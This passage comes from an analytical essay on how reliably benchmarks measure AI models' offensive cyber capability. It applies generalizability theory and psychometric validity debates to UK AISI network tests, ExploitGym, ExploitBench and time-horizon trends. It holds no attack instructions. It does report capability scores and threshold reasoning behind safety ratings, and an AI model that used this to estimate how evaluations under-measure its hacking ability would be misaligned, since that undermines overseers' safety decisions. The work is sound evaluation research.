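A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began with the access of an intruder who already had a foothold inside the company. This is irrelevant easiness for a claim about breaking in from outside, but it barely weakens a claim about what a model can do once inside, which is also where attempts at The Last Ones began. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version so that it can measure breaking in and moving around as different abilities.

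According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results show a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The institute regards them as "a floor, not a ceiling". It considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. A model that finishes one and then the other has certainly advanced, but without that number nobody can use the two networks to measure how far it has advanced or how fast models are improving.

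UK AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. A model can meet OpenAI's definition through either of two criteria, but Zero Energy is relevant only to the one about carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. Even for that criterion, the evidence is incomplete because the foothold was accidental and the criterion requires the model to carry out the attack from end to end.

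The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* goes further and tells all organisations that their risks have changed. That conclusion would be far too broad for a measurement based on one imaginary company. But the NCSC also had a year of other developments to consider, and a warning needs less evidence than a reassurance. If the next network is harder for the models, organisations that strengthened their defences will have lost some money, but a security manager who read GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as proof of safety could have lost much more.

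### The same two models on other targets

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did on three suites, so results can be compared across different targets. FrontierCyber consists of attacks on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks from planning to completion. The third suite is a set of 22 short "atomic" challenges covering network attacks, exploits and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of these at least once.

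| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three suites, as it had on Zero Energy. That the ranking holds across quite different targets is good evidence that the newer model has improved at something broad. The size of the gap does not carry over. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, while on the hard FrontierCyber tasks GPT-6 Astra's score was a little over twice GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 17% of Irregular's hard challenges, so it would be a mistake to infer from its Zero Energy result alone that it was no threat to a hardened target.

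GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. This could be chance if there are few challenges at each level. Or what experts find difficult may be a poor guide to what models find difficult. In that case, evaluators can't make two attack surfaces comparable just by asking experts to match their tasks for difficulty.

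## Why do more tasks from the same platform not solve the problem?

A longer test, the usual remedy for an unreliable score, does not show how models would perform on platforms it leaves out. Twelve C++ tasks, eleven of them from one library, are weak evidence of a model's C++ ability, and a few hundred from many projects would be much stronger evidence. But a company that tests its models only on V8 could collect ten thousand V8 flaws and still not know how those models would rank on the Linux kernel. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of psychometrics, explains why and gives a way to calculate how much extra tasks improve the measurement. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

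### Splitting up a score

Older theories of reliability divided a score into a true part and a single lump of error. Generalizability theory divides the error by source. The invented table of two models on four attack surfaces can show how. Model A scored 60 on browser engines and Model B scored 20. The average of all eight scores in the table is 45. Model A is 5 points better than that on average, and browser engines are 5 points harder than the average surface. That leaves 15 points that neither fact explains:

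60 = 45 + 5 − 5 + 15.

The 15 is the model-by-platform interaction, Model A's particular advantage on browser engines. For Model B the sum is 45 − 5 − 5 − 15 = 20. The models are therefore 40 points apart on browser engines, but 30 of those points come from the interaction and only 10 from a difference that holds across the domain. An evaluator who has only browser tasks can measure the 40-point gap but can't tell how much of it comes from each source.

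Real scores also contain task noise, because a different selection of flaws or a second run on the same ones would give a somewhat different percentage.

For a whole group of models, the theory measures each source by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Write V(m) for the variance of the models' averages across the whole domain, V(mp) for the variance of the interaction, and V(e) for the noise of a single task. The difficulty of the platforms drops out, since it doesn't affect the order of the models. If an evaluator tests P platforms with T tasks on each, the generalizability coefficient is

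V(m) / [V(m) + V(mp)/P + V(e)/(P × T)].

A coefficient of 1 means that all the differences between observed scores would hold across the domain, and 0 means that none would. The formula divides the interaction by the number of platforms, because a model's unusually high and low results on particular platforms tend to cancel out as the suite adds platforms. It divides the noise by the total number of tasks.

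Now set P to 1. As T grows, V(e)/T shrinks towards zero, but V(mp) stays as large as it was, and the coefficient stops at

V(m) / [V(m) + V(mp)].

Adding more tasks from the same platform cannot raise this ceiling. Whether one platform is enough depends on the size of the interaction, V(mp). If V(mp) is tiny, the ceiling is close to 1 and a single platform is enough.

### Paper towels and riflemen

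Education researchers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when American states began replacing multiple-choice questions with practical tasks. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found that measurement error came from the tasks and hardly at all from the graders, although the main worry had been that graders would disagree. In one of their studies, children had to find out which of three paper towels soaked up most water, work out what was inside sealed boxes by connecting batteries and bulbs to them, and test whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places. Many children who did well on one task did badly on another.

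This interaction between student and task accounted for 82% of the variation in that science study, 49% in a mathematics study and 48% in a California state science test. A single task marked by one grader gave coefficients of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.32, respectively. To reach 0.80, a common target, the three tests would have needed about 23, 15 and 8 tasks.

Adults doing their own jobs were no more consistent. The researchers also analyzed tests of 26 Navy machinists in a ship's engine room and 150 Marine riflemen, whose tasks included setting up a helicopter landing zone and giving CPR. The coefficient for a single task was 0.19 for the machinists and 0.12 for the riflemen.

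These results might seem to recommend exactly the longer test that the formula warns against. But the tasks in the calculation were samples from the whole subject or job, so each additional one brought in something new. In the formula they correspond to platforms more than to further flaws in V8. A hundred more sealed boxes would have measured a child's skill with sealed boxes very precisely. (Even the boxes weren't interchangeable, and children who identified the contents of one often failed with the next.)

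The 1993 interpretation also had a fault, which Cronbach and others pointed out in 1997. Most of the children had done each task only once. A child who did badly with the sow bugs might have been bad at that task or might have had a bad day, and one attempt couldn't show which. When the researchers reanalyzed their data for *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, they agreed that part of the variation they had attributed to the tasks came from children performing differently on different occasions.

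### The hidden facet

In generalizability theory, a *facet* is any condition that could have been different, such as the task, the grader, the day or the platform. (Messick's "facets of the construct" uses the word in another sense.) A facet is *hidden* when the data contain only one example of it. The occasion was a hidden facet in the children's single attempts, and the platform is a hidden facet in a suite built entirely on V8.

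The California science test shows how misleading this can be. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, estimates the variance at 0.298 for students, 0.493 for the interaction of student and task, and 0.148 for what remains. Suppose that the state had set just one task and asked two people to grade it. Whatever made a child good at that task would have raised both grades, so the interaction would have counted as ability:

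(0.298 + 0.493) / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.84.

As a measure of science, this test has a coefficient of 0.298/0.939, or 0.32, because only the 0.298 counts as ability. Officials could still have called it an excellent test.

Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". A larger sample doesn't solve it, because the sample still contains only one condition. Replication doesn't solve it either if each analysis contains only one condition, even when the condition changes between replications. His example is a testing company that reports high agreement between graders on dozens of essay questions, analyzed one question at a time. Each figure is inflated in the same way, so their average is too. A study in which the same people face at least two conditions does help, and it can be smaller than the main study and still roughly estimate the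 size of the interaction.

An AI company that runs its V8 suite five times and gets nearly the same ranking each time can easily conclude that the suite is reliable, but these results only show that it is reliable as a test of attacking V8.

### A calculation from ExploitGym

All seven models in *ExploitGym* tried to exploit flaws on three surfaces, so their results give a rough estimate of the interaction. The calculation below is only an illustration, and Wang and colleagues did not make it. It weights the three surfaces equally and uses the success rates with defences off.

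| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.6% | 20.5% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
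| Average | 6.8% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The interaction is the gap between a model's actual score on a surface and the score predicted from the model's average and the surface's average. Mythos Preview is 10.4 points above the overall average and the kernel is 2.7 points below it, so the predicted score for Mythos Preview on the kernel is about 13.1%. Its actual score was 6.2%, nearly seven points lower. The squares of all 21 gaps add up to 105.1. Dividing by 12, which is (7 − 1) × (3 − 1), gives an interaction mean square of 8.76.

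Part of that is task noise. For a success rate p on T tasks, the variance from chance is p(1 − p)/T, which averages 1.82 squared percentage points over the 21 cells. Subtracting this from 8.76 gives a V(mp) of about 6.9.

The variance of the seven model averages is 42.1. A third of the 8.76 has leaked into it, because each average covers only three surfaces, so V(m) is 42.1 − 2.9, or about 39.2. For one surface with unlimited tasks, the ceiling is therefore

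39.2 / (39.2 + 6.9) = 0.85,

and for three surfaces it is 39.2 / (39.2 + 6.9/3) = 0.94.

The coefficient is 0.82 for one surface with roughly as many tasks as ExploitGym has now. Doubling the tasks on that surface would raise it to 0.83, while putting the extra tasks on a second surface would raise it to 0.90.

Someone with only the 185 V8 flaws would have calculated a much higher coefficient, 0.95, because the variance of the seven V8 scores is about 65 and task noise explains only 3 of that. This coefficient is right for a claim about V8, where a special talent for V8 is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. It is too high for a claim about exploiting software in general, because the hidden interaction counts as ability.

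A coefficient of 0.85 is still quite good, but the estimate is too uncertain to give a narrow suite credit for it. With seven models and three surfaces, a standard 95% interval around the 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.96, and even that assumes bell-shaped scores, which these are not. The formula also treats the three surfaces as a random sample of all surfaces, but Wang and colleagues chose them deliberately. Nearly all the flaws are memory errors, so the interaction would probably be larger if the table included web shops and office networks. Using percentages also understates the interaction, because four of the seven models score so close to zero on every surface that they have little room to be relatively better on any of them.

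### Strong models, weak models and close rivals

Those four weak models are also the main reason the coefficient is so high. V(m) measures how far apart the models are, so it depends on which models an evaluator includes. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller groups.

| Models included | V(m) | V(mp) | Ceiling for one surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 39.2 | 6.9 | 0.85 |
| Top three | 25.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 |
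| Top two | 0 (estimate −4.3) | 17.7 | 0 |

A variance can't be negative, but the estimate comes out below zero because the average gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is smaller than one would expect from how much that gap changes between surfaces. The usual practice is to record such an estimate as zero. As *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) explains, this zero means that the design can't separate the effect from noise, and the effect may still exist. Two models and three surfaces also provide very little data.

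Shavelson and colleagues had the same problem with 26 of their students, nearly all of whom scored high. Consistent differences between these students made up only 4% of the variation, and the coefficient was 0.04. This was because the students were too similar for two tasks to rank them, not because the tasks had become worse.

A V8 suite can easily separate GPT-5.5 from GLM-5.1, but a suite built on almost any other surface would have ranked them the same way. The V8 suite is a poor way to decide which of two leading models is the more dangerous attacker, and companies and governments mostly run these tests on leading models.

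Much of this depends on whether the two leaders really swap places on the kernel. GPT-5.5 leads there by only 1.8 standard errors, which could be luck. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the type of program. Mythos Preview led by 6.9 percentage points on ordinary programs and trailed by 5.2 on the kernel, a change of 12.1 points, or 3.3 standard errors (2.8 if measured in odds, as before). We can therefore be fairly sure that Mythos Preview's advantage shrinks on the kernel, but much less sure that GPT-5.5 is better there.

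These standard errors assume that the two models' results are independent, but both models attempted the same flaws. Both succeeded on 91 of them, compared with about 22 expected if the results were independent. Flaws that were easy for one model were evidently easy for the other, so a difference between the models is less likely to be luck. The evidence for the reversal is therefore probably somewhat stronger than it appears from the standard errors.

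But a model's results can change between runs for reasons the formula doesn't cover. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws within two hours in the main experiment, but only 127 in the first two hours of the later six-hour experiment, according to the researchers' chart. Perhaps it worked differently when it had more time. Whatever the cause, a difference of 30 exploits between runs of the same model makes a lead of ten on the kernel look less reliable.

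Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are also close only on the average of these three surfaces with the defences off. On ExploitBench, which leaves V8's sandbox on, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard did so, on two flaws and with a proprietary agent framework. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI likewise considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, based partly on an index that pools several cyber benchmarks. Testing more V8 flaws would make Mythos Preview's lead on V8 more certain, but it would not show how well either model can exploit the kernel.

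### Agent leaderboards

In 2026 several researchers applied generalizability theory to AI agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, covers 22 benchmarks. Its detailed results come from nine of them, including tests of web browsing, customer service and scientific programming, but none of hacking. The evidence for cyber suites is therefore indirect, though the mathematics is the same.

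Within a single benchmark, Hardy and colleagues worried about one facet, the agent framework, or *scaffold*. Some models do relatively better with one scaffold than another, and adding tasks does not remove this interaction from the reliability formula. If each benchmark had kept the same scaffolds, infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

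The same leaderboards were much more reliable for a narrower claim, the ranking of fixed pairs of model and scaffold. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for these pairs, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. A company buying a finished agent can rely on the higher figures, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities usually can't, because criminals can put the model in a scaffold of their own.

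Hardy and colleagues also show that spreading a fixed number of tasks over more platforms improves the coefficient whenever there is any interaction, provided that the new platforms are about as informative as the old ones and cost nothing extra to set up. The noise term V(e)/(P × T) stays the same because the total, P × T, is fixed, while V(mp)/P falls with every platform added. With benchmarks in place of platforms, they project that moving from one benchmark to nine, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would be enough for 0.71, at a cost of roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

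They checked the pooled ranking against four benchmarks they had left out. The pooled ranking agreed with these benchmarks better than a plain average of scores did (mean rank correlation 0.79 versus 0.46), although three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

Smaller studies show how uncertain such estimates can be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures safe behavior rather than capability, reports a coefficient of 0.25 across four benchmarks and four scaffolds, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project by Ho, is closer to cyber capability. Four models tried to find the weaknesses in a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant without doing damage. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of the website's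 11 flaws but only two of the plant's ten, while Claude Haiku found seven on the website and eight at the plant. Ho calculated a coefficient of 0.87 for the models' safety scores, but warned against treating the results as a leaderboard because there were only two scenarios and one run in each.

These coefficients describe how reliably a test ranks models, but a decision about safeguards usually depends on a threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. One reason is that a platform's difficulty affects the scores but cancels out of the rankings. In the ExploitGym calculation, differences in difficulty between surfaces add about 4.3 to the error and lower the ceiling for one surface from 0.85 to 0.78. GPT-5.4 ranks third on both V8 and the kernel, but it exploited 8.1% of the flaws on one and 0.5% on the other. If a company had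 set its limit at 5%, the choice of surface would have decided whether GPT-5.4 exceeded it.

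## Could one general ability make a narrow suite good enough?

Messick counted gaps in a test's coverage as a threat to validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected his concept of validity. Their definition requires only that the attribute exists and that it causes the differences in scores. It does not include coverage.

A mercury thermometer satisfies both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand. The thermometer has only one "item", but nobody says that it underrepresents temperature. Cyber capability might be similar. If a single ability lies behind a model's success on every platform, the 41 flaws in ExploitBench could measure it well enough, and adding kernels and web shops would only measure the same ability again.

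Part of this disagreement is about words. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, explains that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the measuring instrument, while Messick treated it as a property of the inferences people draw. An accurate thermometer in the kitchen can still be poor evidence about the temperature in the attic. Borsboom could call the thermometer valid and the conclusion about the attic a bad inference, while Messick would have said that this interpretation of the reading lacked validity. On either view, judging the attic from the kitchen reading requires finding out how evenly heat spreads through the house.

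The causal definition is also harder to satisfy than it looks. A match held under a thermometer's bulb raises the reading while the room stays cold. Similarly, training a model on V8 exploits can raise its score on a V8 suite without improving its general cyber capability, which breaks the second condition if the suite is supposed to measure that capability. An evaluator who adopts this definition doesn't have to sample attack surfaces, but must show that a single ability exists and causes most of the differences in scores.

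### One cause or a sum of parts

Psychometricians call a construct *reflective* if it is the common cause of its indicators. For example, several thermometers in one room all reflect the same temperature, so they are interchangeable. Removing one reduces precision a little, but the rest still measure the same thing.

A *formative* construct is a composite of its indicators. To get a newborn's Apgar score, for example, a doctor or midwife rates heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adds up the ratings. If the breathing rating were left out, the total would no longer be an Apgar score, and a baby who wasn't breathing could get full marks. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox pointed out in 1991 that the parts of such a composite need not correlate.

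Dropping a part therefore changes a formative construct, while dropping one of several good indicators barely affects the measurement of a reflective one. The invented table of two models on four attack surfaces treated cyber capability as a formative construct, made up only of skill on those four surfaces. Borsboom could fairly object that the example assumed the answer.

Cyber capability is plausibly reflective, meaning that one general ability underlies performance on different targets. Almost any target requires an attacker to read unfamiliar code, guess how it might fail and test the guess, so a model that gets better at these skills should improve everywhere. As this view would predict, the performance gap between Python and other common programming languages has almost closed for the strongest models. In ExploitGym, the top three models also did about as well on V8 as on ordinary programs.

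The first argument for a formative construct is that companies' definitions combine several different skills, as Anthropic's Tier 2 and OpenAI's High level both do. A model that can't keep its foothold doesn't meet the Tier 2 definition, even if it writes exploits well.

High correlations between scores can't show whether one general ability explains them, because the parts of a composite may also correlate. Income, education and occupational prestige tend to go together, but many researchers treat socioeconomic status as a composite of the three. Someone who wins the lottery gains income but not a degree. The equivalent for a language model would be V8 training that raised only its V8 score.

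The answer probably depends on the claim. "Model A is a better hacker than Model B" makes sense as a claim about one underlying ability, and a V8 score could be a fair indicator of that ability. But "Model A is below Tier 2" is a claim about a list of things the model can or can't do, and the score covers only part of that list.

### How much benchmark scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability was responsible. Researchers have since found the same pattern in language models, usually by principal component analysis or factor analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the variation specific to each test.

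*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in a set of scores from recent leading models. That is as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks contribute, and random data would rarely produce a component equal to more than 1.79 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

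Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so the correlation was only modestly lower across subjects. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something general.

But part of the agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, which raises the correlations even between benchmarks on which current models rank differently.

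The number of factors a study finds can also depend on its choice of benchmarks. Studies have found one, two or three factors in language models' scores, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models available and to sets of benchmarks that lack variety. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its single factor partly as a criticism of popular benchmarks, because so many of them seem to measure the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary psychologist relied on too narrow a set of tests when he concluded from four language-heavy ones that intelligence was skill with words.

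Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second component, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, but bad at vision and mathematics. The name suggests that Claude models scored high on it. Attacking software is an agentic task, so if this component is real, an index built mostly from exam questions could rank two models in the wrong order for hacking ability.

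### The same ability or the same format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree more than benchmarks that claim to measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by what its builders said it measured, such as "reasoning" or "bias". The analysis covers 48 of the benchmarks, because four barely separated the models and four others gave unreliable rankings due to answer-format problems.

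Except for summarization, sharing a capability label made little difference to how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark, for example, often agreed as closely with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on another reasoning benchmark.

Answers to individual questions gave much the same result. Desai and colleagues withheld some answers and tried to predict them in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The method can detect real differences, since the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other penalized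 refusing harmless ones.

We should expect this pattern if one general ability causes most of the differences between models, but a shared format could also produce it. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely pairs of benchmarks would agree, using those labeled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. A shared format predicted agreement better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a set answer exactly, and free answers graded by another language model. When the researchers only distinguished model-graded benchmarks from all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

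Psychometricians call this a *method effect*. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring several traits by several methods, to separate agreement due to the trait from agreement due to the method. Most AI benchmarks don't come in such matched sets, so Desai and colleagues had to approximate the design with existing benchmarks.

A benchmark's label can hide how much its scores depend on general ability. BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, asks whether a man or a woman is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models.

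Exploit suites also share a format. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give a model code, tools and a limit on its time or turns, and a program checks the result. A model that is good at long debugger sessions will tend to do well on both, so close agreement between their scores is weaker evidence of a general hacking ability than it appears. Real attackers use debuggers too, so some of this skill belongs to the construct, but an attacker doesn't need it to trick an employee over the phone.

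Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks to save computing power. ExploitBench allows up to 300 turns, so we can't infer from their results how strong the general factor or the method effect is in exploit suites. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the labels, but they suggest that future studies do so. Removing it may reveal narrower abilities.

### Is the general factor just model size?

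In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) proposes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for scale. Larger models do better on nearly everything. People have no equivalent of a parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model), so researchers who use methods designed for people may mistake a model's size for an ability.

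Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle. The average correlation between kinds of puzzle was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

An ordinary factor analysis of the scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. Larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included the tested models' size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, so that scores flatten out near the top and bottom. This analysis found three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He concluded that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

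His own results don't quite support this. When he used the S-shaped relationship without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The general factor broke up because the shape of the curve changed, and adding size made almost no further difference. The thesis is better evidence that the number of factors depends on technical choices than that there is no single general ability.

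In another test, closer to an evaluator's problem, Kearns predicted the top 20% of scores on each puzzle. He estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 puzzles and used the lowest 80% of scores on the puzzle itself to learn how those abilities related to it. His method had a lower average error than an existing method based on principal components (1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64).

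The differences between puzzles were much larger. With his method, the error was 0.10 for logical deduction, 4.84 for working out who is lying, and 5.88 for working out from a timetable when someone could have been somewhere. These are squared errors on a transformed scale, so they are useful only for comparison with each other. Scores on other puzzles predicted the best models' results very well for some puzzles and very badly for others, and nobody could have known which without testing the models on the puzzle itself.

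These are multiple-choice puzzles given to downloadable models, and they are very different from attacks on a network. But if the factor partly reflects size, it should be most useful for comparing small models with large ones, and less useful for comparing two leading models of similar size.

### Does the ability have to exist?

On Borsboom's account, the ability has to exist and cause the scores. A strong first component is not enough to show this, because it only summarizes correlations. Freiesleben considers this requirement too demanding for language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have "reasoning" as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as if it could reason. Researchers who look inside models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding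 numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge.

Freiesleben objects to defending the causal account by equating the capability with the behaviour, because one behaviour doesn't generally cause another. Success on V8 doesn't cause a model to succeed on the kernel, even if the two are correlated.

He also finds Messick's approach incomplete, because it focuses on whether an inference from a score is justified and gives little help in working out what the construct is. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, in which researchers would first write down how the construct relates to other things, then build tests for the individual tasks, and then check whether the correlations match their predictions. This is easier with models than with people, since a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests.

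If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

His argument is philosophical, presents no new data, and concerns capabilities such as reasoning and morality. Whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in V8 is easy to observe, and measuring it doesn't require a theoretical network. Measuring "cyber capability" does seem to require one, but researchers have no theory of hacking as mature as the well-tested theory of human reasoning they can borrow for reasoning tests.

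Freiesleben accepts that the three accounts can complement one another. An evaluator can use a V8 score without first settling whether cyber capability exists in Borsboom's sense, but the general factor would have to be strong enough for the particular use. Ranking models, tracking a trend and checking a threshold have quite different requirements for that factor.

### Putting models in order

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. At that correlation, if scores follow bell curves, a model that leads another by two standard deviations on one benchmark has about a 92% chance of leading on the other. The chance falls to about 75% for a lead of one standard deviation and 55% for a lead of a fifth of a standard deviation.

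These percentages are probably too high for models of the same age, because the 0.68 comes partly from comparing old models with new ones. They may be too low for two kinds of exploit, which have more in common than most pairs of benchmarks. In either case, they fit the ExploitGym results, where scores on any one surface separated the strongest models from the weakest, but the top two models ranked in reverse order on the kernel.

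### Following a trend

METR measures progress with the *time horizon*, which puts tasks of different kinds on a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The average β in METR's original study was about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

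The original tasks were nearly all software and research work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in other areas and added data on Tesla's self-driving system.

| Domain | Time horizon | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubled every 2–6 months |
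| Using a computer through its screen | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

Applying a model's time horizon in programming to clicking through menus would have overestimated the latter by a factor of 40 or more, but applying the doubling time would have been roughly right. METR puts computer use about two years behind the software and reasoning tasks but improving at a similar rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose latest listed update is from May 2026, still reports similar exponential trends across domains but different absolute levels.

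The mathematics shows why a trend can survive a narrow test. Suppose that the horizon on a narrow suite is always c times the horizon in the target domain. On a logarithmic scale,

log₂(narrow horizon) = log₂ c + log₂(target horizon).

The constant c moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so both horizons double equally fast, and an evaluator can measure that rate without knowing c. But predicting when a model will reach a particular level does require knowing c. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the horizon on the narrow suite will reach that level about 16 months before the horizon in the target domain if c is 10, and about 16 months after it if c is a tenth.

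Cyber studies fit this pattern fairly well. Peters (2025) combined five cyber benchmarks and estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every five months and was only six minutes for the best models in June 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. That study found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and was about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

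The two studies found similar doubling times but very different time horizons. The two models in the Lyptus study came out in February 2026, eight months after Peters's estimate. At his rate of growth, his six-minute horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by then, but Lyptus found ten times that. The studies must have differed in their tasks, their estimates of human time or how they ran the models. Peters acknowledged that his human times came largely from a benchmark whose times weren't comparable with others, which could explain much of the gap between his results and METR's.

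UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks, including reverse engineering and attacks on web applications. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on this suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, which require a related but broader set of skills. The similarity is encouraging, but METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, and both estimates depend on many of the same leading models.

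Trends are also uncertain. Three months earlier, UK AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost threefold in a year, compared with almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released after February, then did much better than either estimate would have predicted.

The constant c may also change over time. Heavy training on the kind of task in a suite would make the suite's trend steeper than the target domain's. Some domains, such as self-driving, improve much more slowly. METR also suspects that people build benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect progress soon, so benchmark trends may look more alike than they would in a fairer sample of human work.

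### Judging a level against a threshold

The most demanding use of a narrow score is to compare it with a threshold. Differences in difficulty between platforms do not change a ranking, but they can move a score across a threshold, and even a perfect general factor would not remove them.

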